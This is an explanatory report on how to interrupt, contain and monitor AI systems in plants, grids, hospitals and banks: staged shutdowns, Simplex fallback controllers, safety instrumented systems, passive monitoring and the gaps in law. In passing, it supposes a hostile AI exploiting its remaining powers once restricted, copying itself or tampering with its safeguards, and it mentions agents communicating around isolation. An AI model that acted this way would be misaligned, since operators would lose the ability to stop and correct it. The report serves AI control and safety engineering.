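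A halt at any of these sites does not undo sent messages, completed payments or altered records. The list is also incomplete. In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents, which were meant to be isolated from one another, communicated through a shared software repository. Closing that repository would have been another way to interrupt them.

For a physical process, the connection to the control system matters most, because the AI can't move a valve without it. The plant's operators normally control that connection and can cut it without asking anyone. They then have to deal with whatever is still under way, such as a queued command or a pump halfway through starting.

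If several companies have to act to interrupt a system, Perez wants them to agree on a binding plan before it goes into use. Voluntary cooperation has worked in the past, but precariously. Security companies and internet registries together contained the Conficker computer worm, which began spreading in 2008, but a participant later said that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". The plan also has to cover how to verify a stop command, since an agent that obeys any plausible order is easy to hijack. Perez wants both this check and the means of enforcing the stop to work independently of the agent.

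### Milder measures than a shutdown

Because an alarm may be false, it is useful to have a response short of a full stop. In the earlier illustration, an alarm had an 8.3% chance of being real, a missed fault cost $10 million and a stop cost $2 million, so stopping was worthwhile only above 20%. Suppose the operator could instead limit how fast the AI changes anything, at a cost of $100,000, and that this would prevent half the loss. The limit is worthwhile if the probability of a real fault exceeds $100,000 divided by $5 million, or 2%. The alarm's 8.3% is well above that threshold, so the operator should apply the limit, which also leaves time for a second check.

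Early signs of trouble are often weak. Perez cites an experiment in which a monitor caught about 95% of AI agents' violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. Such a warning may not justify shutting down a plant, but it could justify slowing the AI down.

Slowing the AI is the mildest measure. It stays in charge, but separate software limits the size or speed of its changes. Operators can go further and remove particular permissions, so that the AI can still adjust a pump but not switch it off, or can only make recommendations. In August 2026, when OpenAI couldn't rule out that its model Astra had reached a critical level of hacking ability, it paused internal uses that lacked stronger security and tested the model in isolation with restricted tools, but development continued. Similarly, Tesla's 2023 recall over its Autosteer feature used a software update to add restrictions and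 driver alerts to about two million cars, all of which stayed on the road.

Another option is to hold the last safe output, the last command that passed the checks. This works well for a valve in a steady process, but an insulin pump that kept repeating a mealtime dose could be dangerous. Operators can also go back to an earlier version of the AI if it still works with the current sensors and doesn't share the fault. Full shutdown comes last on most lists, but the order depends on the process. For the insulin pump, switching the algorithm off and returning to the preset hourly rate is safer than holding the last dose.

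### Delays and the return to service

Stopping an agent can't undo what it has already finished. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent sells a portfolio faster than its owner can read the confirmations. He proposes that for certain actions the law require a waiting period between the instruction and its irreversible effect. A bank would hold a transfer before settling it, and a deleted file would stay recoverable during that period. He would limit such delays to actions harmful enough to justify them, with exceptions where waiting is dangerous. For example, a plant could delay an order to shut down a large boiler, but not an order to open a relief valve.

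A staged stop also includes conditions for starting again, and aviation has the most developed practice for setting them. After two fatal crashes involving automated flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, China grounded the model on March 11, 2019. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) followed on March 13, the last of the main regulators to act. This was within days of the second crash, before anyone had established the cause. Even this emergency order let aircraft already in the air continue to their next planned landing.

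The order set no date for the fleet's return. The FAA lifted it in November 2020, after specifying the corrections every aircraft needed before flying again. Boeing had to change the software, pilots needed new training, and regulators had to review and recertify the aircraft. The FAA had handled the Boeing 787 the same way in 2013, when operators had to modify the batteries before flying, whether or not the accident investigation was complete.

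The AI industry has gone through something similar once, though no law required it. After Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it trained a filter to block the demonstrated way around the model's safeguards, the government checked the fix, and access returned in stages by July 1. Perez wants every emergency order to name the conditions for resuming and the person who certifies them. He also wants orders to expire unless the authority shows again that they are necessary.

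A grounded aircraft is safe while it stays parked, and the 737 MAX was grounded for 20 months. If an AI that runs part of a power grid had to pass a review that long, its replacement would have to keep the grid running throughout.

### What the law leaves out

Perez found binding stop duties in seven instruments. Four of them (California's AI Transparency Act, two Chinese regulations and South Korea's newer AI law) can only interrupt a service or somebody's use of it, not the running system itself. None of the forty instruments he surveyed sets out a full sequence for stopping a system, and none specifies which site to halt first, who confirms that the system has stopped, or who may restart it. The closest thing to a rule on preserving evidence is in one of the Chinese regulations, which requires records to be stored when a provider limits or stops a service over a major security threat.

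The EU's AI Act requires a safe state but doesn't explain how to reach it. It sets the order in which companies and authorities notify one another, but not the order in which they act. No instrument in force covers the servers an agent runs on, the processors or the electricity supply. The safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI provide for delaying development or release, but not for halting a model already in use.

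The gap is somewhat smaller for physical processes than these findings suggest, because Perez left out laws on activities that existed before AI. A chemical plant that installs an AI controller, for example, still has to follow the rules on orderly shutdown. But those rules cover shutting down the plant, so they offer little help to an operator who wants to remove the AI and keep the plant running.

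### An illustration: scheduling a utility's generators

This example and its numbers are invented. A utility's AI system sends each power station an output target every five minutes and decides when generating units start up and shut down. A separate controller keeps the frequency steady by drawing on 500 megawatts of reserve. If the reserve runs out, relays begin to disconnect customers.

It is morning, and demand is rising by 10 MW a minute. The worst thing the AI could do is order the stations to cut their output, which they can do at 240 MW a minute. The gap would then grow by 250 MW a minute and use up the reserve in two minutes. The utility has planned this sequence:

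| Stage | Trigger | Who authorizes it | What changes | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | Targets differ by more than 5% from those of a simple formula | Nobody; it is automatic | Separate software caps output changes at 15 MW a minute and blocks unit start-ups and shutdowns | 30 seconds |
| Hold | The operator can't explain the difference | The operator on shift | The AI loses permission to send targets; stations return to the last ones that passed the check | 5 minutes later |
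| Hand over | The hold is in place | The shift supervisor | A conventional program takes over scheduling; the supervisor confirms or cancels each unfinished order | 15 minutes later |
| Shut down and secure | The handover is complete | The head of grid operations | Engineers stop the AI, cancel its passwords, save its records and watch for further commands from it | The same day |

The size of the reserve sets the time limits. In the worst case, the first 30 seconds use up 125 MW. With the cap in place, the gap grows by at most 25 MW a minute, so the next five minutes use up to another 125 MW. During the hold, only the rise in demand draws further on the reserve. Even if the stations stay at their reduced output, fifteen minutes of rising demand use 150 MW, which leaves 100 MW at the end of the handover. If the automatic check took a minute instead of 30 seconds, the reserve would run out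 two and a half minutes before the handover ended.

Even in normal operation, an order to shut down a large unit takes effect after ten minutes, because the unit may need many hours to restart. Any operator may skip straight to the hold at any stage. If a command from the AI arrives after the AI has lost permission, the control system cuts off the AI's server without waiting for human approval.

To restart the AI, engineers have to find the cause of the fault, fix it, and replay the incident to show that the fault doesn't recur. The AI then computes targets for two weeks without sending them, while staff compare them with the conventional program's. The utility also repeats the handover test with the AI fully disconnected. After an engineer from outside the team that runs the AI signs off on the results, the utility restores the AI's powers in the reverse of the order in which it removed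 them, lifting the cap on the AI's changes last.

### The time that stages allow

Supporters of an immediate stop object that every stage gives a bad system more time. A faulty AI keeps making mistakes, and a hostile one learns from the first restriction that its overseers suspect it and can then use its remaining powers.

One reply is that the time allowed should depend on the process safety time. In the utility's case that is two minutes at first, which is too short for a meeting and probably even a phone call, so the first stage has to be automatic and remove the AI's most dangerous power. Each restriction slows the damage the AI could do, which leaves more time for the next stage. With a fusion plasma that hits the wall within milliseconds, there is no time for stages, and the AI has to be removed at once.

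This reply is convincing when the danger is physical and someone has measured it. A utility knows how fast its generators can cut their output. It doesn't know how fast an AI with network access could copy itself or tamper with other systems, so for those dangers it is prudent to assume there is no time to stop in stages. The shutdown sequence also has to run on equipment the AI can't reach. In 2017 investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware, later named Triton, that was built to reprogram the plant's safety controllers. They found it only because it had accidentally shut the plant down.

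People can be slow or mistaken too. In 2014, alarms at DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, showed high pressure in the equipment. The operators blamed a familiar problem with condensed water, but the cause was methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical whose release killed four workers. A plan that relies on somebody interpreting an alarm should therefore specify what happens if nobody does so in time. For example, the utility could make the hold automatic after five minutes.

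The objection also shows a limit of the comparison with chemical plants. A reactor has to be shut down slowly because of the heat and pressure inside it, which is a reason to stop the process in stages but not to leave a suspect AI in charge meanwhile. The utility gives its AI five minutes under a cap because most alarms are false. If the utility were sure of a fault, it should go straight to the hold. The hold is needed only because the conventional program takes fifteen minutes to take over. A program that was already running and ready could replace the AI at the first alarm.

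## The case for a process that can run without the AI

If the utility's conventional program were already running, its operators could stop the AI on a doubtful alarm without much worry. An unnecessary stop would waste some fuel, because the simpler program schedules less efficiently, but would do little other harm. Engineers who favor this approach put most of their effort into the replacement. They try to reduce the harm an interruption causes, so that people can be less sure something is wrong before stopping the AI.

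A working fallback also covers interruptions that the operator didn't choose. A plant can lose its AI because of a software crash, a broken cable, a supplier's bankruptcy or, as happened with Claude Fable 5, a government order. In joint guidance, CISA and ASD's ACSC (Australia's national cyber security center) ask operators to set performance and safety thresholds below which a process goes back to non-AI control, and to update their existing safety and incident procedures with ways to bypass or replace the AI. Operators should also ask vendors whether a product can work without continuous access to the vendor's cloud, and agree with them on when the operator may switch off its AI features.

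### Two controllers and a switch

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering work, traces to a 2001 paper by Sha. An advanced controller runs the process most of the time. It performs well, but nobody has proved it safe, and it may be a neural network. A simpler backup controller performs worse, but engineers have verified it. A decision module switches between them. At every check, it goes through these steps:

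1. It reads the state of the process from the sensors.
2. It predicts where the advanced controller's proposed command would leave the process by the next check.
3. If the backup could still keep the process safe from there, the command goes through.
4. Otherwise the module blocks the command and puts the backup in charge.

The AI can output anything, as long as the backup could still bring the process back to safety afterwards. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) explain in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that the proof of safety concerns the backup and the switch, so it gets no harder as the AI grows more complex, and engineers don't have to repeat it after every update. They add that the design should increase confidence in a system, but that engineers still need some grounds for confidence in the main controller itself.

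The third step depends on knowing where the backup can still succeed. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it breaks no safety limit. The recoverable region is the set of admissible states from which the backup can keep the process within its limits from then on. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall, moving at 100 miles per hour. Its state is admissible because it hasn't hit anything, but it can't brake in time, so the switch has to act earlier, while the car can still stop.

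### How much room the AI gets

A small example shows how to calculate the switching point. Let x be how far a process has drifted from its target, and suppose that

x′ = 0.5x + u

where x′ is the change in x per second and u is the control, which can be anything between −1 and 1. Without control, any drift feeds on itself, somewhat like the temperature in an overheating reactor.

The backup's strongest push against a positive drift is u = −1. At x = 2 this cancels the growth, since 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0, so the backup can only hold the process there. It can bring x down if x is below 2, but it can't stop the drift from growing above 2. The same holds on the negative side, so the recoverable region is |x| ≤ 2. Recovery from near the edge is slow. At full strength, the backup needs about 4.6 seconds to bring x from 1.9 to 1, and about 9.2 seconds from 1.99.

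Suppose the decision module checks every Δ seconds, and that between checks the AI pushes the wrong way as hard as it can, with u = 1. After Δ seconds, x will have grown to (x + 2)e^(0.5Δ) − 2. For the backup to succeed, that must be no more than 2, so the switch must act by the time x reaches

x = 4e^(−0.5Δ) − 2

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture* describes a common shortcut, which is to shrink the region by the most the state can change in one timestep. Here the state changes by at most 2 per second inside the region, so the shortcut puts the switching point at 2 − 2Δ.

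| Time between checks | Latest safe switching point | Switching point by the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| 0.2 seconds | 1.62 | 1.60 |
| 0.5 seconds | 1.12 | 1.00 |
| 1 second | 0.43 | 0 |

When checks are frequent, the shortcut barely reduces the range in which the AI can have control, but with checks every second it reduces that range to nothing. If checks are more than about 1.39 seconds apart, even the exact formula gives a negative switching point. An AI that started right on target could then push the process beyond the backup's ability to recover it before the next check, so the AI shouldn't have control at all. Any handover delay adds to the time between checks. If checks come every 0.2 seconds and the backup needs another 0.3 seconds to take over, the switching point is 1.12.

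The formula assumes the worst possible command, but a decision module that checks the actual command can be less restrictive. At x = 1.7, with checks every 0.2 seconds, a command of u = 1 would take the process to 2.09, so the module must block it. The module can allow a command of u = 0, which would take the process only to 1.88.

A cautious backup leaves the AI less room. If engineers have verified the backup only for pushes of up to 0.6, it can hold the process only up to x = 1.2. With checks every 0.2 seconds, the backup may then take over from the AI at x = 0.90 instead of 1.62. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) try to reduce this loss in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* by calculating the recoverable region more tightly in advance and keeping several backups, so the module can pick one that suits the situation. They tested the design in simulations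 and on a real path-following robot with a learned controller. The design kept the robot safe even when they injected faults, and each decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, less than a tenth of the time between control updates.

### Runtime assurance in aircraft

Engineers call the wider family of such designs runtime assurance. It suits aviation because an aircraft in flight has no harmless "off" state. A backup can keep the vehicle moving safely instead, by putting an airplane into a safe circling pattern or a spacecraft into a safe orbit. Commercial aviation also allows only about one failure per billion flight hours, a rate too low to check with test flights.

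The US Air Force has used one such system for over a decade, though it supervises human pilots. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in an F-16 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds while an instructor shouted over the radio. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. On its page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the Air Force Research Laboratory credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014.

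The backup in this case is a single fixed maneuver. The system keeps predicting the path the aircraft would take if the maneuver began now, and starts the maneuver when that path comes too close to the terrain. Its designers ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second, and preventing collisions third. They put not interfering above preventing collisions because pilots can switch the system off, and one said that a single needless pull-up would probably make them do so. The designers therefore had pilots dive toward the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on the results, they decided that an automatic recovery was not a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. Plant operators would probably also turn off a backup that took over too readily.

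### Handing over without a jolt

When a process sits at the switching point, control can flip back and forth between the two controllers, and this chatter wears out valves and motors. A latched system avoids it by keeping the backup in control until a separate condition holds. The F-16 system gives back control once the aircraft is clear of the ground, while others wait for a person to reset them. A manual reset makes more sense for an AI that might be faulty, because otherwise the AI could regain control moments after causing trouble.

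A conventional controller can also cause a jolt when it takes over. A PI controller acts partly on its running total of past errors. If it stands by while the AI holds the temperature slightly away from the controller's own target, the total keeps growing, and the first command after the handover may open the valve fully. To prevent this, engineers make the standby controller track the valve's position, a technique known as bumpless transfer. If the valve is 40% open at the handover and the current error accounts for 10 percentage points of that, the controller sets its running-total term to 30 points. Its first command is then also 40%, and it adjusts the valve gradually from there.

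Bumpless transfer is the wrong choice if the AI's last command was dangerous. In the worked example, a backup that takes over at the edge of the region has to push at full strength immediately. A gentle handover has to start earlier, which leaves the AI a smaller region to operate in.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, avoided a sudden switch by blending the two sets of commands. Their system, Guardrails, repeatedly simulates a backup maneuver, a level 180-degree turn, and finds h, the smallest safety margin along the simulated path. The aircraft then follows

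(1 − λ) × the pilot's command + λ × the backup's command, with λ = e^(−βh)

where β is a constant that sets how early the backup starts to contribute. Far from any limit, λ is close to 0 and the pilot flies normally. When no margin is left, λ is 1 and the backup has full control.

In September 2024, Guardrails completed 14 test points on a modified F-16, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. It kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet. In a separate test, the force on the pilot exceeded its limit by fractions of a g because the aircraft responds to commands with a slight delay. A human flew the aircraft in all of these tests, so they show that a gradual handover works on a real aircraft but not how well it would restrain an AI pilot.

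Jäger and colleagues point out that blending has its own risk, because two reasonable commands can cancel each other out. If the AI steers left around a post and the backup steers right, the average command steers straight into the post.

### Independent safety systems in plants

Process plants have long used automatic shutdown systems, which engineers call safety instrumented systems. Their sensors, logic computer and valves are separate from the equipment that runs the plant, and they act when a reading passes a fixed limit. They are blunter than a Simplex backup because they usually shut the process down instead of keeping it running.

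The standard IEC 61511 grades safety instrumented systems by how often they may fail when needed. Level 1 allows failure in fewer than one in 10 demands, level 2 in fewer than one in 100, and level 3 in fewer than one in 1,000. Plants often install three sensors and act when two of them agree. If each sensor has an independent 1% chance of missing a dangerous pressure, the chance that at least two miss it is about 0.03%. The same arithmetic applies to false readings, so this arrangement also reduces false stops.

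With such a system in place, as at ENEOS, operators can give an AI controller some freedom without trusting it completely. But the system protects only against dangers that an engineer foresaw and set a limit for, and it works best where a safe state exists.

### Fallbacks in cooling, medicine and cars

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how Google let an AI control the cooling of several data centers in 2018. An earlier version only recommended actions, but operators found that carrying them out took too much work. In the new version, an AI in the cloud read thousands of sensors every five minutes and chose settings to save energy. It discarded actions in which it had low confidence and checked the rest against the operators' safety limits. The local control system then checked those actions against its own limits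 before carrying them out.

If the AI broke a safety constraint, the system moved automatically and smoothly to a neutral state. Operators could also leave AI mode at any time and return to the rules that had run the cooling before. Because those rules already existed, the fallback took little extra work. According to Gamble and Gao, the AI's improvement over past efficiency rose from 12% to about 30% in nine months, so an interruption would mainly have meant losing those efficiency gains.

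Google gave up some possible savings for safety by confining the AI to a narrower operating range. ENEOS later limited its AI in a similar way. Google planned to widen its AI's operating range as the technology matured, which would make the fallback harder to maintain. If an AI runs equipment in conditions the old rules never had to handle, engineers have to check again that those rules can take over.

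Medical devices usually need a better fallback than switching off. The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) guidance *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) covers devices that measure something in the body and adjust treatment automatically, such as ventilators that set oxygen levels, systems that infuse drugs to keep blood pressure steady, and automatic insulin pumps. A summary by the regulatory-affairs firm RegDesk describes a fallback mode as the state a device enters when it stops operating because it has detected a fault. FDA Law Blog's *Keeping the Patient in the Loop* reports that the draft guidance listed fallback modes among the safety features that manufacturers could describe in their applications. The guidance isn't binding, and it gives no specific advice on machine learning. The FDA recommends that manufacturers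 discuss machine-learning designs with the agency.

An insulin pump's preset hourly rate is a useful fallback because it needs no glucose reading, so it still works if the sensor fails along with the algorithm. But the pump cannot remove insulin. If a faulty algorithm has delivered a large overdose, neither the preset rate nor a complete halt can undo it, and the patient needs sugar or medical help. In the terms of the Simplex design, the patient has already left the region from which the backup can recover. A safeguard therefore has to limit each dose before the pump delivers it, taking into account the insulin still active from earlier doses.

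The usual fallback for driverless cars is what SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, calls the minimal risk condition. This is a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. Some cars rely on a person to take over, but a driverless car has to reach this condition by itself, ideally at the side of the road.

A stopped car is usually safe for its passengers, but it can block a fire engine, and many cars that depend on the same service can stop at once. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that runtime assurance for cars has mainly dealt with avoiding collisions and staying on the road, not with whether the vehicle can still complete its task. An ambulance may also need to complete its trip to keep a patient safe.

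### When no simple controller will do

Some processes are too complicated to be run by any controller that engineers can verify in advance. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) propose checking the backup's plans while the system runs, so that the backup can be a neural network. Hobbs and colleagues describe the general idea, in which the backup keeps proposing paths that end in a state known to be safe and a monitor checks each one. If the backup fails to find a new safe path, the system follows the last one that passed. In one of Mehmood and colleagues' case studies, neural networks that sometimes output unsafe commands still prevented collisions in groups of F-16s.

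This extends the method to harder problems, but it still needs an accurate model of the process and a safe state to reach. Much of the work AI does in a hospital or a bank has neither. If a hospital uses a language model to sort incoming patients by urgency, no equation describes how the waiting room changes, and there is no boundary at which a switch should act. Nurses and doctors will probably take over the sorting, but they may not handle as many patients.

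### A duty to keep essential services going

For such cases, Perez proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities be legally required to keep essential services running whenever an AI system is interrupted. They would have to provide only a minimum level of service, such as triaging patients, authorizing payments or maintaining the water supply, and each sector would have its own rules defining that minimum. The authority that can order a stop would also need a plan for working without the systems it might switch off.

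The idea comes from climate law, which covers both reducing a risk and adapting to the harm that still occurs. Perez assumes that some attempts to stop an AI will fail, so he also wants organizations to keep offline copies of essential records, out of the AI's reach, and to test that they can restore them.

American hospitals, grid operators and banks already have to plan for emergencies and recovery, but Perez finds no rule that requires them to be able to deliver their services without AI. The EU's AI Act says only that high-risk systems "may" achieve robustness through redundancy, which may include backup plans.

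A defined minimum level of service is cheaper to maintain than a full replacement for the AI, and easier to test. A hospital could show in a drill that its staff can sort a set number of urgent patients per hour without the AI. One reason to make this minimum a legal duty is that a bank that keeps enough staff to work without AI has higher costs than a competitor that doesn't, and customers can't easily see the difference until something fails. Setting the level is difficult. A bank can approve fewer payments for a day, but a grid operator has to balance supply and demand at every moment, even if it serves fewer customers.

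Perez would also require makers of AI-controlled physical equipment to fit a clearly marked manual control that anyone present could use to start a safe stop. On a household robot, for example, this would work like the stop button on an escalator. On a hospital ward, it would have to hand over to a fallback instead of cutting the power. If the fallback is good enough, pressing the button as a prank or by mistake does little harm, so the ward can let anyone stop the AI immediately without permission.

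### Faults that disable both controllers

A backup is much less useful if it fails at the same time as the AI. Suppose each is down for one hour in 1,000. If their failures are independent, both are down for one hour in a million. If 5% of the failures have a cause that disables both, this rises to about one hour in 20,000, roughly 50 times as often.

*GURU* cites Liu and Ma (2026) for the finding that, in the digital control systems of nuclear plants, the main concern about shared-cause failures is a software fault present in every identical copy. The established defense is to build the second system differently. An earlier version of the same AI may share the current version's faults, so it is a poor choice as the only fallback.

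Different software doesn't help if both controllers rely on the same broken thermometer. According to AFRL, the F-16's collision-avoidance system relies on GPS and a digital map of the terrain. Hobbs and colleagues describe how a failed navigation sensor could make such a system roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The designers therefore added monitors that prevent an automatic recovery when a supporting system has failed. CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest training plant staff to check the AI's output against other sensors, or by looking and listening themselves.

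The switch can fail too. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the advanced controller. The design's guarantee depends on the backup and the decision module running correctly, so if all three share a computer and it crashes, the process has no controller.

### The cost of upkeep

The calculations behind the backup need updating whenever the process changes. In the worked example, suppose deposits in the cooling system raise the growth rate from 0.5 to 0.6. The backup can now hold the process only up to x = 1.67, and with checks every 0.2 seconds, the switch has to act at 1.29. If nobody updates the old setting of 1.62, the switch will act too late, even though the backup controller works perfectly.

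Operators can cause the same problem by using the AI to run a process closer to its limits. A utility whose AI forecasts demand well may decide to hold less reserve. The conventional program could once have taken over safely, but it may need the reserve that the utility has given up. If so, the utility has to pay for the larger reserve or accept that it can no longer stop the AI safely.

That makes a backup hard to defend in a budget. Suppose it costs $1 million a year to maintain and reduces the cost of each interruption from $2 million to $200,000. With four interruptions a year, it saves $7.2 million a year. If a more reliable AI needs only one interruption every five years, the backup saves an average of $360,000 a year and looks like a waste of money, because it costs more than that to maintain.

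This calculation leaves out the savings from alarms that the operator can now afford to act on. In the earlier illustration, letting the AI continue after an alarm had an expected cost of about $830,000 (8.3% of $10 million). Stopping it for $200,000 saves about $630,000 per alarm, so two such alarms a year would more than pay for the upkeep. The operator gets these savings only if the fallback works when needed, which requires regular tests and, where people are the fallback, regular practice.

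### Attacks on the safety layer

A separate backup protects against an attacker only if the attacker can't reach it. Early Simplex designs ran the main controller, the backup and the decision module as application software, according to *S3A* (2012), a paper on securing such systems against malware. A later version moved the last two to a separate chip. *S3A* uses this separation to guard against malicious code in the main controller, and cites the Stuxnet worm, which reprogrammed industrial controllers. The same reasoning applies to an AI that could tamper with its own safeguards.

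The Triton malware shows that separate hardware isn't enough. In 2017, attackers at a Saudi petrochemical plant got into a workstation that engineers used to program the safety controllers. Each controller had a physical key switch that could block reprogramming, but it had been left in the position that allowed changes. The plant shut down because redundant processors inside the safety system failed a check that compared their programs. If the attackers had made no mistake, they could have disabled the protection without visibly affecting production, and operators would have found out only when they needed the safety system.

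Therefore, neither the AI nor any computer it can control should be able to write to the backup, the switch or the safety instrumented system. But engineers sometimes have to change these systems, for instance to move the switching point from 1.62 to 1.29. Permanent remote access makes these changes easy but gives an attacker a way in. It is safer to require someone to turn a key by hand before changes can be made, provided that they turn it back afterwards.

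## The case for watching without touching, as industrial plants do

Security staff can interrupt a plant just by inspecting it. Some controllers crash when they receive a message their software can't handle, so engineers prefer passive monitoring, in which they work from copies of the plant's traffic or records and send nothing to the equipment. Supporters of the fourth approach would oversee AI systems in the same way. They would also keep the AI out of the control path, so that the operators would lose only its advice if it were stopped.

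### Inspections that went wrong

A ping sweep sends an "are you there?" message to every address on a network and lists the devices that answer. It is harmless on an office network. *Penetration Testing of Industrial Control Systems* (Duggan, 2005), a report from Sandia National Laboratories, describes what happened when somebody ran one on a live network that controlled nine-foot robot arms. One arm, whose controller had been on standby, became active and swung around 180 degrees, but the person in the room happened to be out of reach.

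In a chip factory, a ping sweep meant only to inventory the network froze a system that controlled the making of integrated circuits, ruining $50,000 worth of silicon wafers. A gas utility hired a security firm to test its office network, and the testers strayed into a part of the network connected directly to the control system. The control system locked up, and the utility couldn't send gas through its pipelines for four hours.

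Duggan explains that control systems stay in service much longer than office computers, so their processors are often generations out of date and their networks are slow. A scan can overwhelm both. The systems' software also handles only a narrow range of messages in normal use, so sloppy programming may go unnoticed until a scanner sends messages outside that range.

Duggan gives no names or dates for these incidents. *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023), a handbook from the US standards institute NIST, repeats all three almost word for word and cites Duggan, so the stories rest on one source over twenty years old. But the weakness is well established. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in 2006, two water pumps failed because their controllers had stopped responding, and operators had to shut down a reactor by hand. Later tests showed that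 the controllers crashed when network traffic was too heavy. LMU's *OT Security Notes* (2026) still warn that scanners can crash industrial controllers.

Routine maintenance can do more damage than a scan. Stouffer and colleagues describe a security patch for equipment that controlled a large engineering oven at NASA. The patch and its reboot stopped the oven, which led to a fire that destroyed spacecraft hardware. The reboot also interfered with the alarm, so nobody discovered the fire for three and a half hours. At the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia in 2008, a single Windows computer restarted after an update and reset data on the control system. The safety systems treated the missing data as a drop in cooling water, and the plant went into an emergency shutdown for 48 hours.

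### How plants watch instead

Engineers copy traffic with a tap or a mirrored port. A tap is a device on the cable that duplicates everything passing in both directions, and traffic keeps flowing if the tap loses power. A mirrored port is a setting on a network switch that sends a copy of other ports' traffic to a spare one. It costs less but, according to LMU's notes, may drop some data when the network is busy. Stouffer and colleagues add that both methods can slow the OT system down, especially mirrored ports, so even passive monitoring can affect the plant slightly.

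The copies can leave the plant over a one-way link, called a data diode. In a typical design, the plant's end of an optical fiber has a transmitter but no receiver, so nobody outside can send anything back through it, whatever software they control.

On the far side, software decodes the traffic. This is often easy because many industrial protocols are unencrypted. A message in Modbus, a common protocol, consists mainly of a code for the operation (such as reading or writing), an address in the controller's memory, and a value. The monitor can therefore record that an engineer's workstation set a pump's target speed to 400.

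Engineers then run the monitor in a learning mode to record a baseline of which devices normally communicate, how often, and with what commands. Plants suit this method because the same machines may exchange the same messages for years. An unfamiliar laptop stands out, as does a write command from a computer that normally only reads. Stouffer and colleagues recommend that the baseline also cover how the staff and the physical process normally behave. They want people who know the plant to help interpret the alerts, since some events that suggest a break-in elsewhere are routine in OT.

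They also advise setting alert thresholds according to how long a response takes. Suppose an unstaffed tank must not exceed 90°C, can heat up by 2°C a minute, and is 15 minutes' drive from the nearest technician. The alert has to sound at 60°C or below. If the tank normally reaches 65°C on hot afternoons, the technician will often be called out to false alarms in summer.

Some questions still seem to require a scan. Duggan lists substitutes for the usual steps of a security test:

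| What the tester wants to know | Usual method on an office network | Safer method in a plant |
|---|---|---|
| Which devices are on the network | Ping sweep | Read the tables that switches and routers already keep, follow the cables, or listen to the traffic |
| Which services a device offers | Scan it from outside | Check on the device itself, or scan a duplicate |
| Which known weaknesses it has | Run a vulnerability scanner | Look up its software version in a public database, or scan a duplicate |

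None of these sends test traffic to equipment that is running a process. When a test on the live system is unavoidable, it should wait for a maintenance window. Duggan also wants the control-room staff to know about any test in advance, and wants people who can run the process by hand to be present if manual control is possible.

### What the security agencies advise for AI

The joint guidance from CISA and its partner agencies applies many of these practices to AI. It recommends that the plant push data out to the AI and give it no standing connection back in, so that an attacker who takes over the AI has no ready-made route into the plant. If the data has to reach a business network, it should travel one way and pass through an audited holding area.

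The agencies want language models kept out of safety decisions because these models can produce plausible but false information. They also doubt that AI in general is reliable enough to make critical decisions alone in industrial settings. They start from the principle that humans are responsible for safety, whatever tools they use. When an AI is changing the control logic, for instance, the agencies want operators to build in points where a person has to step in, such as when a reading crosses a safety threshold or a second sensor disagrees.

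For monitoring, they ask operators to list every AI component and everything that relies on one, and to log inputs and outputs. The AI should have its own identity in those logs, so that an investigator can tell its actions from those of a person or another machine. In their example, an AI with read-only access to plant data predicts when equipment will need maintenance. A separate statistical check flags unusual predictions, operators see the results on their normal screens, and a log records every input and output with the time.

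The agencies recommend testing an AI first on equipment set aside for testing, then on a more realistic system that may include real hardware, and only then in production. They also want a fallback to non-AI control. The guidance is voluntary and doesn't specify how quickly operators should notice that an AI has gone wrong.

Keeping a person between the AI and the equipment also has drawbacks. Google let its data-center AI control the cooling directly because operators had found it too much work to carry out its recommendations. An operator who gets tired of checking the recommendations and just enters them all adds delay but little oversight. An advisory AI is no use for controlling a fusion plasma, which needs corrections within milliseconds.

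### The monitoring rule for the American grid

Monitoring inside control networks will soon be mandatory for much of the US power grid. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the grid's reliability standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. According to NERC's *Project 2025-02 Internal Network Security Monitoring Standard Revision*, FERC approved the monitoring standard CIP-015-1 on June 26, 2025, and at the same time told NERC to extend it.

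The standard deals with intruders who have already got past a utility's outer defenses. Its main requirement, according to *Internal Network Security Monitoring* (Georgoulis, 2026), a presentation for the Texas grid's reliability regulator, is that utilities have documented processes for detecting and evaluating unusual activity on the networks inside their security perimeter, and choose which traffic to collect based on risk. The requirement covers the systems that matter most to the grid, and those of medium importance if they can be reached from outside.

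FERC approved the extended version, CIP-015-2, on August 10, 2026. Dragos' *FERC Approves NERC CIP-015-2* (2026) explains that the extension also covers equipment such as firewalls, the servers that control access to buildings, and engineers' workstations. Neither version is enforceable yet. CIP-015-1 takes effect at control centers on October 1, 2028. CIP-015-2 will replace it a year later and will apply to the remaining sites in stages, ending on October 1, 2031.

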